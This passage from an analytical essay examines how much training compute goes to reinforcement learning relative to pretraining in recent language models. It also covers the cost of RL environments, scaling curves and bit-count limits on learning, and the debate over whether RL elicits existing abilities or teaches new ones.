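| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training relative to pretraining, in cost | Over 10% | Disclosed in *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| January 2026 | Qwen | Post-training relative to pretraining | About 5% | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel |
| January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-training relative to pretraining | Under 5% | Estimated by Kourabi and Patel |
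| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Post-training relative to the base model's pretraining | Over 100% | Cursor's figure, as reported by Digital Applied |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Cursor's continued pretraining and RL as a share of all compute | About 85% | Cursor's figure, as reported by Creeta |

### Whether RL compute caught up by 2026

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

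The forecast follows from arithmetic. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Erdil's estimate for R1. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months and the frontier grew fourfold a year, RL would close that gap in 8 to 15 months. Correcting the R1 estimate makes the gap at least ten times wider but adds only about four to seven months. The forecast depends much more on the assumed growth rate of RL compute than on the starting point, and that rate came from a single pair of models.

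If xAI's statement about Grok 4 is accurate, one company had reached this point within two months of the forecast, since xAI's pretraining runs were among the largest in the world. Cursor's figures do not test the forecast in the same way, because its base models are much smaller. Pretraining a model with 32 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Kimi K2.5 took that much, Cursor's additional training came to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek's 10% was a share of an even smaller pretraining run. If Kourabi and Patel are right, Google, which had some of the largest pretraining runs, was far from parity when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

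No public figure establishes how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic have used for RL. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the training compute of closed models has been limited since early 2025, but its estimates of the companies' chips show that they had enough hardware for 10²⁶ FLOP of RL. It estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Even at 5% of that speed, a tenth of OpenAI's end-of-2025 capacity could have completed 10²⁶ FLOP in about four and a half months.

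The forecast was plausible and may have come true at some companies, but the public evidence doesn't confirm it at any of them. Even without parity, the first premise of the reply is doubtful. At DeepSeek, which did its own pretraining and published its costs, post-training rose from 0.2% of the pretraining figure to more than 10% in a year. Pretraining still accounted for most of the compute, but its share was 91%, well below 99.9%.

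### Spending on tasks and environments

RL also requires tasks to practise on, most of which developers have to build or buy. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell RL environments for a study published by Epoch AI. They cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

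Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, but said especially complex software work could cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and a buyer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website for models to practise clicking and typing on costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees priced a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack at around $300,000.

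Running the tasks can cost more than buying them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates a cost of $1.50 per rollout, based on about 100,000 tokens at Grok 4's price of $15 per million output tokens. Mechanize expected rollouts to become five times longer within a year, which would raise the cost to $7.50. Barber and Denain cite its resulting estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task, enough for 320 rollouts at that price. Mechanize sells environments and was arguing against buying cheap ones, so it had an interest in a high estimate. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggested $10 to $1,000 for a hard agentic coding task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. A commenter thought this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

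DeepSeek's figures imply a much lower cost. At the $2 per GPU-hour the company uses in its reports, 10% of the original pretraining cost is about $530,000. DeepSeek created 85,000 prompts for training V3.2 on agent tasks. If its budget was close to that 10%, it spent at most about $6 per prompt, since some of the money went to mathematics and other reasoning. Mechanize's estimate assumes much longer rollouts and uses the price a customer pays for a larger company's model, which includes a profit margin. Still, the gap between $6 and $2,400 is too wide for anyone to work out a company's RL compute from the number of tasks it buys.

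Even $1 billion for environments would be small next to the cost of chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. They expected Anthropic, though smaller, to spend far more on compute than on environments too. The environment budget is better evidence that RL is growing than of how large it is. The same is true of a remark by Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Rane said that more than half of Scale's training work involved RL, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). That figure covers only what customers order from one supplier, and customers don't need a supplier for most of their pretraining text.

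### Compute outside the final training run

The percentages so far describe the training of particular models, but most research compute goes to other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on the final training runs of their released models with their total R&D compute spending. The final runs, including pretraining and post-training, accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the company never released.

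The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from documents the companies filed before going public, while Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%.

Denain and Wu measured spending, which again gives a different result from counting FLOP. In their calculations, they assumed that pretraining runs chips at 15% to 35% of maximum speed and RL at 1% to 10%, although elsewhere in the article they give 5% to 20% for RL. If a company spent the same amount on both, with pretraining at 25% and RL at 5%, RL would perform a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining.

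These findings matter for the reply because a model can act during an RL experiment just as it can during a final run. No company has published how much of its experimental compute involves RL, but the amount may be considerable. The *Olmo 3* team ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings, because RL theory is less developed than pretraining theory and the best settings are hard to predict. DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 excludes the trials it first ran on a smaller model. The finished model's FLOP count therefore understates how much its developer's models acted during development.

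### How much of the RL is agentic

RL can take up a large share of a model's training compute even if the model spent little of its training acting. Nearly all of R1's RL was reasoning RL. Guo and colleagues write that the model could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. A grader ran the model's code to check its answers, but nothing else it wrote was executed. R1's 142,000 GPU-hours of RL are therefore evidence against the premise that nearly all compute goes into training on stored text, but only very weak evidence against the premise that no person or program carries out what the model writes.

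For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, agentic coding, agentic search and general agent tasks, and built more than 1,800 environments. It trained the final model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage, and reported one budget for all of post-training, which doesn't show how much compute went to agent tasks. The number of tasks of each kind wouldn't show this either, because a coding agent's rollout may be many times longer than the answer to a mathematics problem. The split is clearer for Composer, because Cursor trains it as a coding agent and its RL is mostly agentic.

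The market for tasks suggests that the agentic part is growing. Barber and Denain's interviewees described mathematics and coding as the original domains, but one thought mathematics might now be shrinking. The interviewees saw the most growth in office work, such as updating customer records or building spreadsheets, and expected longer tasks that span several programs. Purchases probably exaggerate the shift, because mathematics problems need no simulated software and a lab can produce them cheaply without buying environments.

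According to Kourabi and Patel, labs also save records of agent runs and reuse them in later stages of training, including mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected material after the main pretraining run. DeepSeek similarly used its specialist models to write training examples for the final V3.2 model. Training on such records counts as prediction in a FLOP count, even though a model had to act to produce them.

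## How much each unit of reinforcement learning compute teaches

The third premise of the inert-pretraining reply is that the model acquires nearly all of its ability without acting. This assumes that a FLOP of RL teaches the model about as much as a FLOP of pretraining. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring how scores rise with RL compute and by calculating how much information a score can carry.

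### How pass rates rise with RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure what a model gains as RL continues. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each of them 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate, R. It followed an S-shaped curve:

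R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and C is the RL compute so far. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1. It reaches 0.40 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 after 8,000, about 0.58 after 32,000 and about 0.59 after 128,000. With an exponent of 2, it would reach about 0.58 after only 8,000 GPU-hours.

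Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict pass rates over the next 50,000. The actual rates stayed close to the prediction. They did the same with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 45,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction. A developer can therefore use the early part of a run to forecast a run two or three times as long, if the model, problems and method stay the same. The results don't support forecasts for a hundred times the compute or for a different kind of task.

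The ceiling also depends on the method. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing outputs of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. Most other choices, such as how to normalize the scores, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute, so a model can learn more from each FLOP of RL when it starts out stronger. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its performance after RL.

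In Khatri and colleagues' formula, the gain from RL depends on how C compares with the midpoint, C_mid. The formula doesn't include the size of the pretraining run, so an RL stage with a tiny share of the compute can still deliver most of the gain available from RL if C is well past C_mid. This undermines the idea that RL and pretraining FLOP add up on a single logarithmic curve, on which a tiny RL stage would have almost no effect.

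### How to spend a fixed budget

The same amount of RL can also teach more or less depending on how a developer divides it up. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this question, using three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They measured compute by the total number of rollouts:

C = (problems per batch) × (rollouts per problem) × (number of updates)

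With a small budget, the best results came from few rollouts per problem and many updates. As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the main model initially solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, it rose to about 512, and 2,048 brought no further benefit. On hard problems, which the model solved in at most 6% of attempts, it levelled off earlier. On the easy set, varying the number of problems per batch changed the final score by only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for rollouts per problem.

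On the easy problems, extra rollouts made the model more reliable, increasing the share of problems it solved four times out of four. On the hard problems, they increased the share it solved at least once in four attempts. A group in which every attempt fails gives GRPO no training signal, and if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight has an 8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 128 has a 72% chance. But when a model almost never succeeds, even large groups mostly waste compute, and Cheng and colleagues found it better to make more frequent updates on problems where the model was already making progress.

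Neither study covers agentic RL, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work. The closest equivalent is an Apple study, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), in which Szot, Abnar and colleagues trained 849 models on artificial tasks that involved calling tools and changing databases. They derived a formula that predicts a model's success from the number and variety of its training tasks. The formula stayed accurate on runs with up to 16 times the compute of any run used to fit it, with an average error of about 0.03 on their normalized score. At larger budgets, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks that used the existing ones.

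However, Szot and colleagues trained these models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, because running RL for every setting was "prohibitively expensive". Their formula therefore describes learning from recorded attempts. Few public measurements exist of how much a model learns per FLOP of agentic RL.

### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that the returns to RL compute are poor. He compares it with inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions. Inference compute grows with the length of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

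When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute for the same gain, so matching 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much RL. (Taken at face value, the scores in the second chart imply a factor of about 4,300 for a 60-point gain.) OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar result, in which 10,000 times as much RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

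Ord also compared models at different output lengths. o3, trained with ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests. Ord thought this fit the pattern, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord started from the roughly hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between successive GPT generations. Two earlier estimates suggested that matching the resulting improvement would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Doubling the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in RL compute. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it combines a slope from mathematics scores with estimates made in other settings, one of them a study of board games.

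Ord argues that scaling up RL looked efficient only because RL started with so little compute. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected that after RL compute grew by another factor of 10 or 100, further scaling would add substantially to total compute.

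Ord also argued that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer thinking. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, did only slightly better than its predecessor when both wrote the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which RL had made useful. A developer has to pay for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

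Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little evidence for the factor of 10,000. Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. He found a version with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold ranges, but it still covers only one company's models on one competition.

Epoch AI also thought RL had probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It pointed to Khatri and colleagues' comparison of training methods, in which the best method's scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO's. If OpenAI's slope doubled, RL would match inference on Ord's measure, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI acknowledged that Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI. But it argued that OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL while RL was a small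 part of the total cost, and that better and more varied tasks had probably helped since. It had no newer training curve from a leading company to confirm this.

Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

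Ord's figure is therefore a reasonable description of o1 and o3 on mathematics, but a poor basis for predicting later models. Ord and Epoch AI agree that RL improves performance largely by making longer outputs useful. For the training period, this matters more than Ord's figure, because a model writes those long outputs in its rollouts as well as after release. In agentic RL, the outputs include tool calls, so a model that can make good use of longer outputs also takes more actions during training.

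### How many bits a score carries

Barak's argument that interaction with the world returns too few bits to specify a model doesn't depend on any company's charts. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, learning whether a rollout passed provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

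This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. At 1% or 99%, it is only about 0.08 bits, because the result is almost certain in advance. When Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run, which kept the scores informative.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines explained why the limit applies to the whole update. GRPO and similar methods multiply a rollout's advantage by the change to the weights that would make the rollout more likely. That change depends on the model and on what happened in the rollout, but not on how the grader scores it. Everything the update contains about the grader's standard therefore comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take K values, the update contains at most log₂ K bits about that standard, regardless of the model's size or the rollout's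 length.

In an RL stage of ten million rollouts scored pass or fail, the scores carry at most 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes) at a pass rate of 50%, and about 810,000 bits (100 kilobytes) at 1%. Thinking Machines puts a language model's typical loss at about one bit per token, so the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining offer about 1.5 × 10¹³ bits, or nearly two terabytes. By this count, pretraining offers about 1.5 million times as much information as the RL stage at a 50% pass rate, and 18 million times as much at 1%.

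A developer can bring RL's compute close to pretraining's just by lengthening the tasks, without increasing how much the model can learn from the scores. If each rollout has 10,000 tokens, the model generates 10¹¹ tokens. At eight FLOP per weight per token, RL then uses about 0.9% as much compute as pretraining. That rises to 9% with rollouts of 100,000 tokens and 90% with rollouts of a million, but the scores still carry at most ten million bits.

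Real training runs are similar in size. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used about 5.3 million rollouts, so its scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 700 kilobytes.

Ord reached a similar conclusion in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimated that pretraining provides about three bits per token for most of its length, while RL on long tasks provides less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. He later suggested that this fits with the shallow slope in OpenAI's charts, but a low information rate can only partly explain that slope. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative per FLOP, scores would start rising later but just as steeply on a logarithmic compute axis. The curve flattens only if information per FLOP falls during training, which may happen as rollouts get longer.

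The bound supports Barak's view of where a model's information comes from. It doesn't support the claim that training is safe, because it limits how much a model learns from acting, not how much the model acts. A developer needs more rollouts when each one teaches less. If each of the ten million rollouts contains 50 commands, the model runs 500 million commands in sandboxes and gets at most 1.25 megabytes of information about what earns a high score.

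### What a few bits can do

The bit counts for pretraining and RL are both upper limits, and they measure different things. Much of the information in pretraining text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's example), but whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

A few bits can also make a large difference when they select among things a model can already do. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of about a million. Suppose a pretrained model uses a sound method in one attempt out of 100 and an unsound one in the rest. Selecting the sound method takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the model then used that method every time, its pass rate would rise from 1% to nearly 100%. Teaching the method to a model that had never encountered it could take far more bits.

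In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful update can be. They kept all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and used RL to adjust only 13 additional numbers (26 bytes in total), which controlled a change along directions already prominent in the model's weights. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%, and reached 95% with 120 numbers. When they instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, 13 numbers raised accuracy only to 83%.

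The 15-point gain probably overstates how much better the model became at mathematics. In another comparison in the same paper, with a baseline taken from earlier work, adjusting 13 numbers raised the same model's score from 88.2% to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain may come from learning the answer format the grader expected. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed larger updates. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six sets of problems, adjusting 196 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, while adjusting all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

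Thinking Machines found the same pattern with larger updates. LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. In the company's experiments, even the smallest standard add-on, with about 3 million weights for a model of 8 billion, learned as well from RL on mathematics as full training did. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores carried at most 320,000 bits, well within what the add-on could store. When trained to imitate large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

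These experiments support Barak's bound but weaken the conclusion he needs from it. RL adds very little information to a model, but that small addition can still account for much of what the model can do on a test. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that only a small fraction of the token positions in a rollout carry useful signal.

Ord hypothesizes that RL succeeds because it teaches a narrow range of skills in depth. Pretraining covers every subject people have written about, so a better pretrained model tends to improve even in areas nobody was targeting. Ord expected RL to bring fewer such gains. If so, a model's total ability may still come mostly from pretraining, while its skill at running commands and completing long tasks depends much more on RL, because those are the tasks developers choose for RL training.

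### Feedback that carries more than one bit

The one-bit limit comes from the pass-or-fail score. Developers can use other feedback, such as a score with partial credit, which can carry several bits. Schulman also noted that the limit may apply only to the family of methods that includes GRPO. A model trained to predict the results of its actions could learn much more from each rollout. Developers already do something similar when they train models on saved records of agent runs using next-token prediction.

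Inserting hints where a mistake occurred, as Cursor does, is another way around the limit. Each hint gives the model a set of probabilities to imitate for that turn, one for each token it might have written.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to entire answers. After a program fails, the model is shown the error message, which might be a division by zero on line 73 with the input that caused it. The model then recalculates the probability of each token in its failed attempt, and training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-weight model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses a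 related method that shows the model a correct solution instead of an error message, and reports that the model learns mathematics with four to eight times fewer tokens than with GRPO.

A stronger model can also act as the teacher and grade every token the student writes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* presents this as a remedy for RL's fixed number of bits per rollout. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model trained this way scored 70% on AIME after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. The method only works if someone has already trained a stronger teacher. Having another model judge the steps of a rollout also uses compute, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts when it compares ways to spend an RL budget.

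The speed-ups in these studies range from about four to ten times. Grading each of 10,000 tokens can supply thousands of times as many bits as a single pass or fail, so most of the extra bits evidently teach the model little. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* offers a possible reason. It finds that the teacher's grades contain a lot of noise, and that most of the student's improvement comes from making unlikely tokens even less likely, not from the teacher's guidance.

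## Whether acting teaches new abilities or brings out old ones

A model's scores can rise sharply during RL even if it learns nothing new, because a few bits of information are enough to select a good method it already had. Researchers call this elicitation. Whether RL elicits abilities or teaches new ones matters for the third premise of the reply, because if RL only elicits abilities, they came from pretraining, however much compute RL uses.

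### Giving a model many attempts

To tell elicitation from new learning, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving that problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. Pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a test has four problems, and RL changes the model's chance of solving each one as follows:

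| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 60% | 95% |
| Problem B | 20% | 80% |
| Problem C | 4% | 45% |
| Problem D | 0% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 21% | 55% |
| Pass@256 | 75% | 75% |

Even before RL, the model is almost certain to solve problem C at least once in 256 attempts, so making it more reliable on C leaves pass@256 unchanged. If RL had also taught the model to solve D in 2% of attempts, pass@1 would have risen by only another half point, but pass@256 would have risen from 75% to over 99%.

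In practice, researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts at a problem and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the same models before RL) overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-weight base model with 128 attempts outscored its RL-trained version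 by about 9%.

In a closer study, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 training steps and 28.3% after 450. Pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% after 150 steps and 63.9% after 450, a net loss of about 43 problems. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results after about 150 steps, and all left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

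The RL-trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could already solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to answers that the RL-trained model wrote, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Guessing would help base models more, because RL tends to make a model's wrong answers less varied. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. For five of the six problems where they could judge the base model's reasoning, it had produced at least one sound solution.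 They found the same pattern on programming problems, which are much harder to guess because the code has to pass a set of tests.

A more recent report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes the same result on a small scale. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the RL-trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer RL run because of this result, but acknowledged that 30 problems were too few for a precise estimate.

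### Longer training and harder problems

Researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion with ProRL (prolonged RL, 2025), reporting that models trained with it solved tasks the base model never solved. ProRL uses more training steps and a wide range of tasks. Training also discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, and ProRL periodically resets that copy. *What Broke & Why* did not test this method and treats the question as open.

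Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer an explanation of how both sides could be right. A model gives each possible token v a score z(v), from which it calculates the token's probability π(v). Their formula for the average effect of a GRPO update on this score simplifies to

Δz(v) = η π(v) [A(v) − Ā]

A(v) is the token's advantage, Ā is the average advantage over all tokens, and η sets the size of the update. The factor π(v) appears because the model can learn only from tokens it tries. Suppose method X has a probability of 30% and method Y 0.1%, and both lead to correct answers. The score for X then rises 300 times as fast. Early RL therefore strengthens X, while Y stays rare or becomes rarer, which would lower pass@k on problems that only Y can solve.

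Once the model uses X nearly all the time, Ā approaches the advantage of X, and training raises X's probability less and less. If Y earns a higher reward on average, each rare use of Y now raises Y's probability and lowers X's. Long training could therefore expand what a model can do. But under pass-or-fail scoring, Y can earn more than X only if X sometimes fails. The model also has to try Y occasionally, and a group of eight attempts would include it less than 1% of the time. The analysis mainly treats the choice of a single token, so it shows how ProRL's result is possible but doesn't establish that ProRL worked this way.

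Whether RL teaches new abilities also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. They measured difficulty by the number of operations a solution required, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10. RL made the models more reliable on these problems but never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved. The gains reached 42%, and guessing cannot explain them because an answer counted only if every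 step was correct.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could learn to solve problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL failed when simple problems in the new setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. In these experiments, RL taught the models to combine skills in longer chains, but pretraining had to teach the skills first. Zhang and colleagues think this explains Yue and colleagues' result, since pretraining text already covers ordinary mathematics and programming problems thoroughly.

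When a model can't solve a problem, a developer can add help from a stronger model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But here the new reasoning came from the teacher, and RL consolidated it.

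### What RL changed in chess models

In chess, researchers can see what RL does to individual decisions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, in the same stages that developers use for language models. In pretraining, the models predicted the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Four tokens represented each move: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached, and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary had only 81 tokens, compared with tens of thousands for a language model.

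The models then learned to reason before moving. Shen and colleagues used a pretrained model to write several ways a game might continue, arranged these as a tree, and trained the models to write out such a tree followed by the best line. During RL, the models practiced on chess puzzles with one correct move at every turn. After a correct move, the program played the opponent's reply and the model moved again. A wrong move ended the attempt. The model scored 1 for playing the whole solution and 0 otherwise. This resembles agentic RL in that what the model reads next depends on what it just did.

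RL raised pass@1 at every model size studied in detail. It also raised pass@16 for the smallest of these models, which had 20 million weights, but for the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Additional pretraining often improved the larger models' pass@16 more than the same amount of RL did.

Shen and colleagues also compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. If RL simply sharpened the model's preferences, likely moves would become likelier by the same formula in every position, but that formula fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These gains and losses partly cancelled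 out, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

If a model plays a move just under 5% of the time, it still has a better than even chance of playing it at least once in 16 tries. Raising that probability therefore counts as elicitation by the pass@k test. But if a puzzle requires three moves and the model plays each correct one 5% of the time, it solves the puzzle once in 8,000 attempts on average, and has only a 3% chance of solving it within 256. If RL raises each probability to 50%, the model has an 88% chance of solving the puzzle within 16 attempts. The model can then solve a puzzle that it could not solve in practice before, even though RL has taught it nothing new about any single move.

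### The best share of compute for RL

Shen and colleagues also used the chess experiments to find which division of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL gave the highest pass@1. They took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and used the rest of the budget for RL. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. With little pretraining, the model was too weak to benefit much from RL. As the budget grew, additional pretraining helped less and less, and RL became the better use of the remaining compute.

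They summarized the results in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL, L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g to the pass rate. Pretraining affects both terms, since a lower loss raises f and more tokens raise g. Shen and colleagues used the formula to find both the best model size and the best division of compute between pretraining and RL. They estimated that RL's share should rise from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million.

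The direction of this result is more likely than the exact percentages to apply to large language models. The runs behind the formula used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP for pretraining or RL, while DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 33,000 times as much. The chess models were also trained on a single subject, so all their pretraining prepared them for the puzzles, whereas a general model's pretraining covers much that RL never tests. The percentages also apply only to pass@1, and a developer who cared more about pass@16 would often put more compute into pretraining.

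Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a language model of 1 billion weights, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to faster improvement during RL and higher scores after it. This supports the formula's general shape outside chess, but the experiment measured only pass@1, so it doesn't show whether RL in mathematics also brings out rare correct steps.

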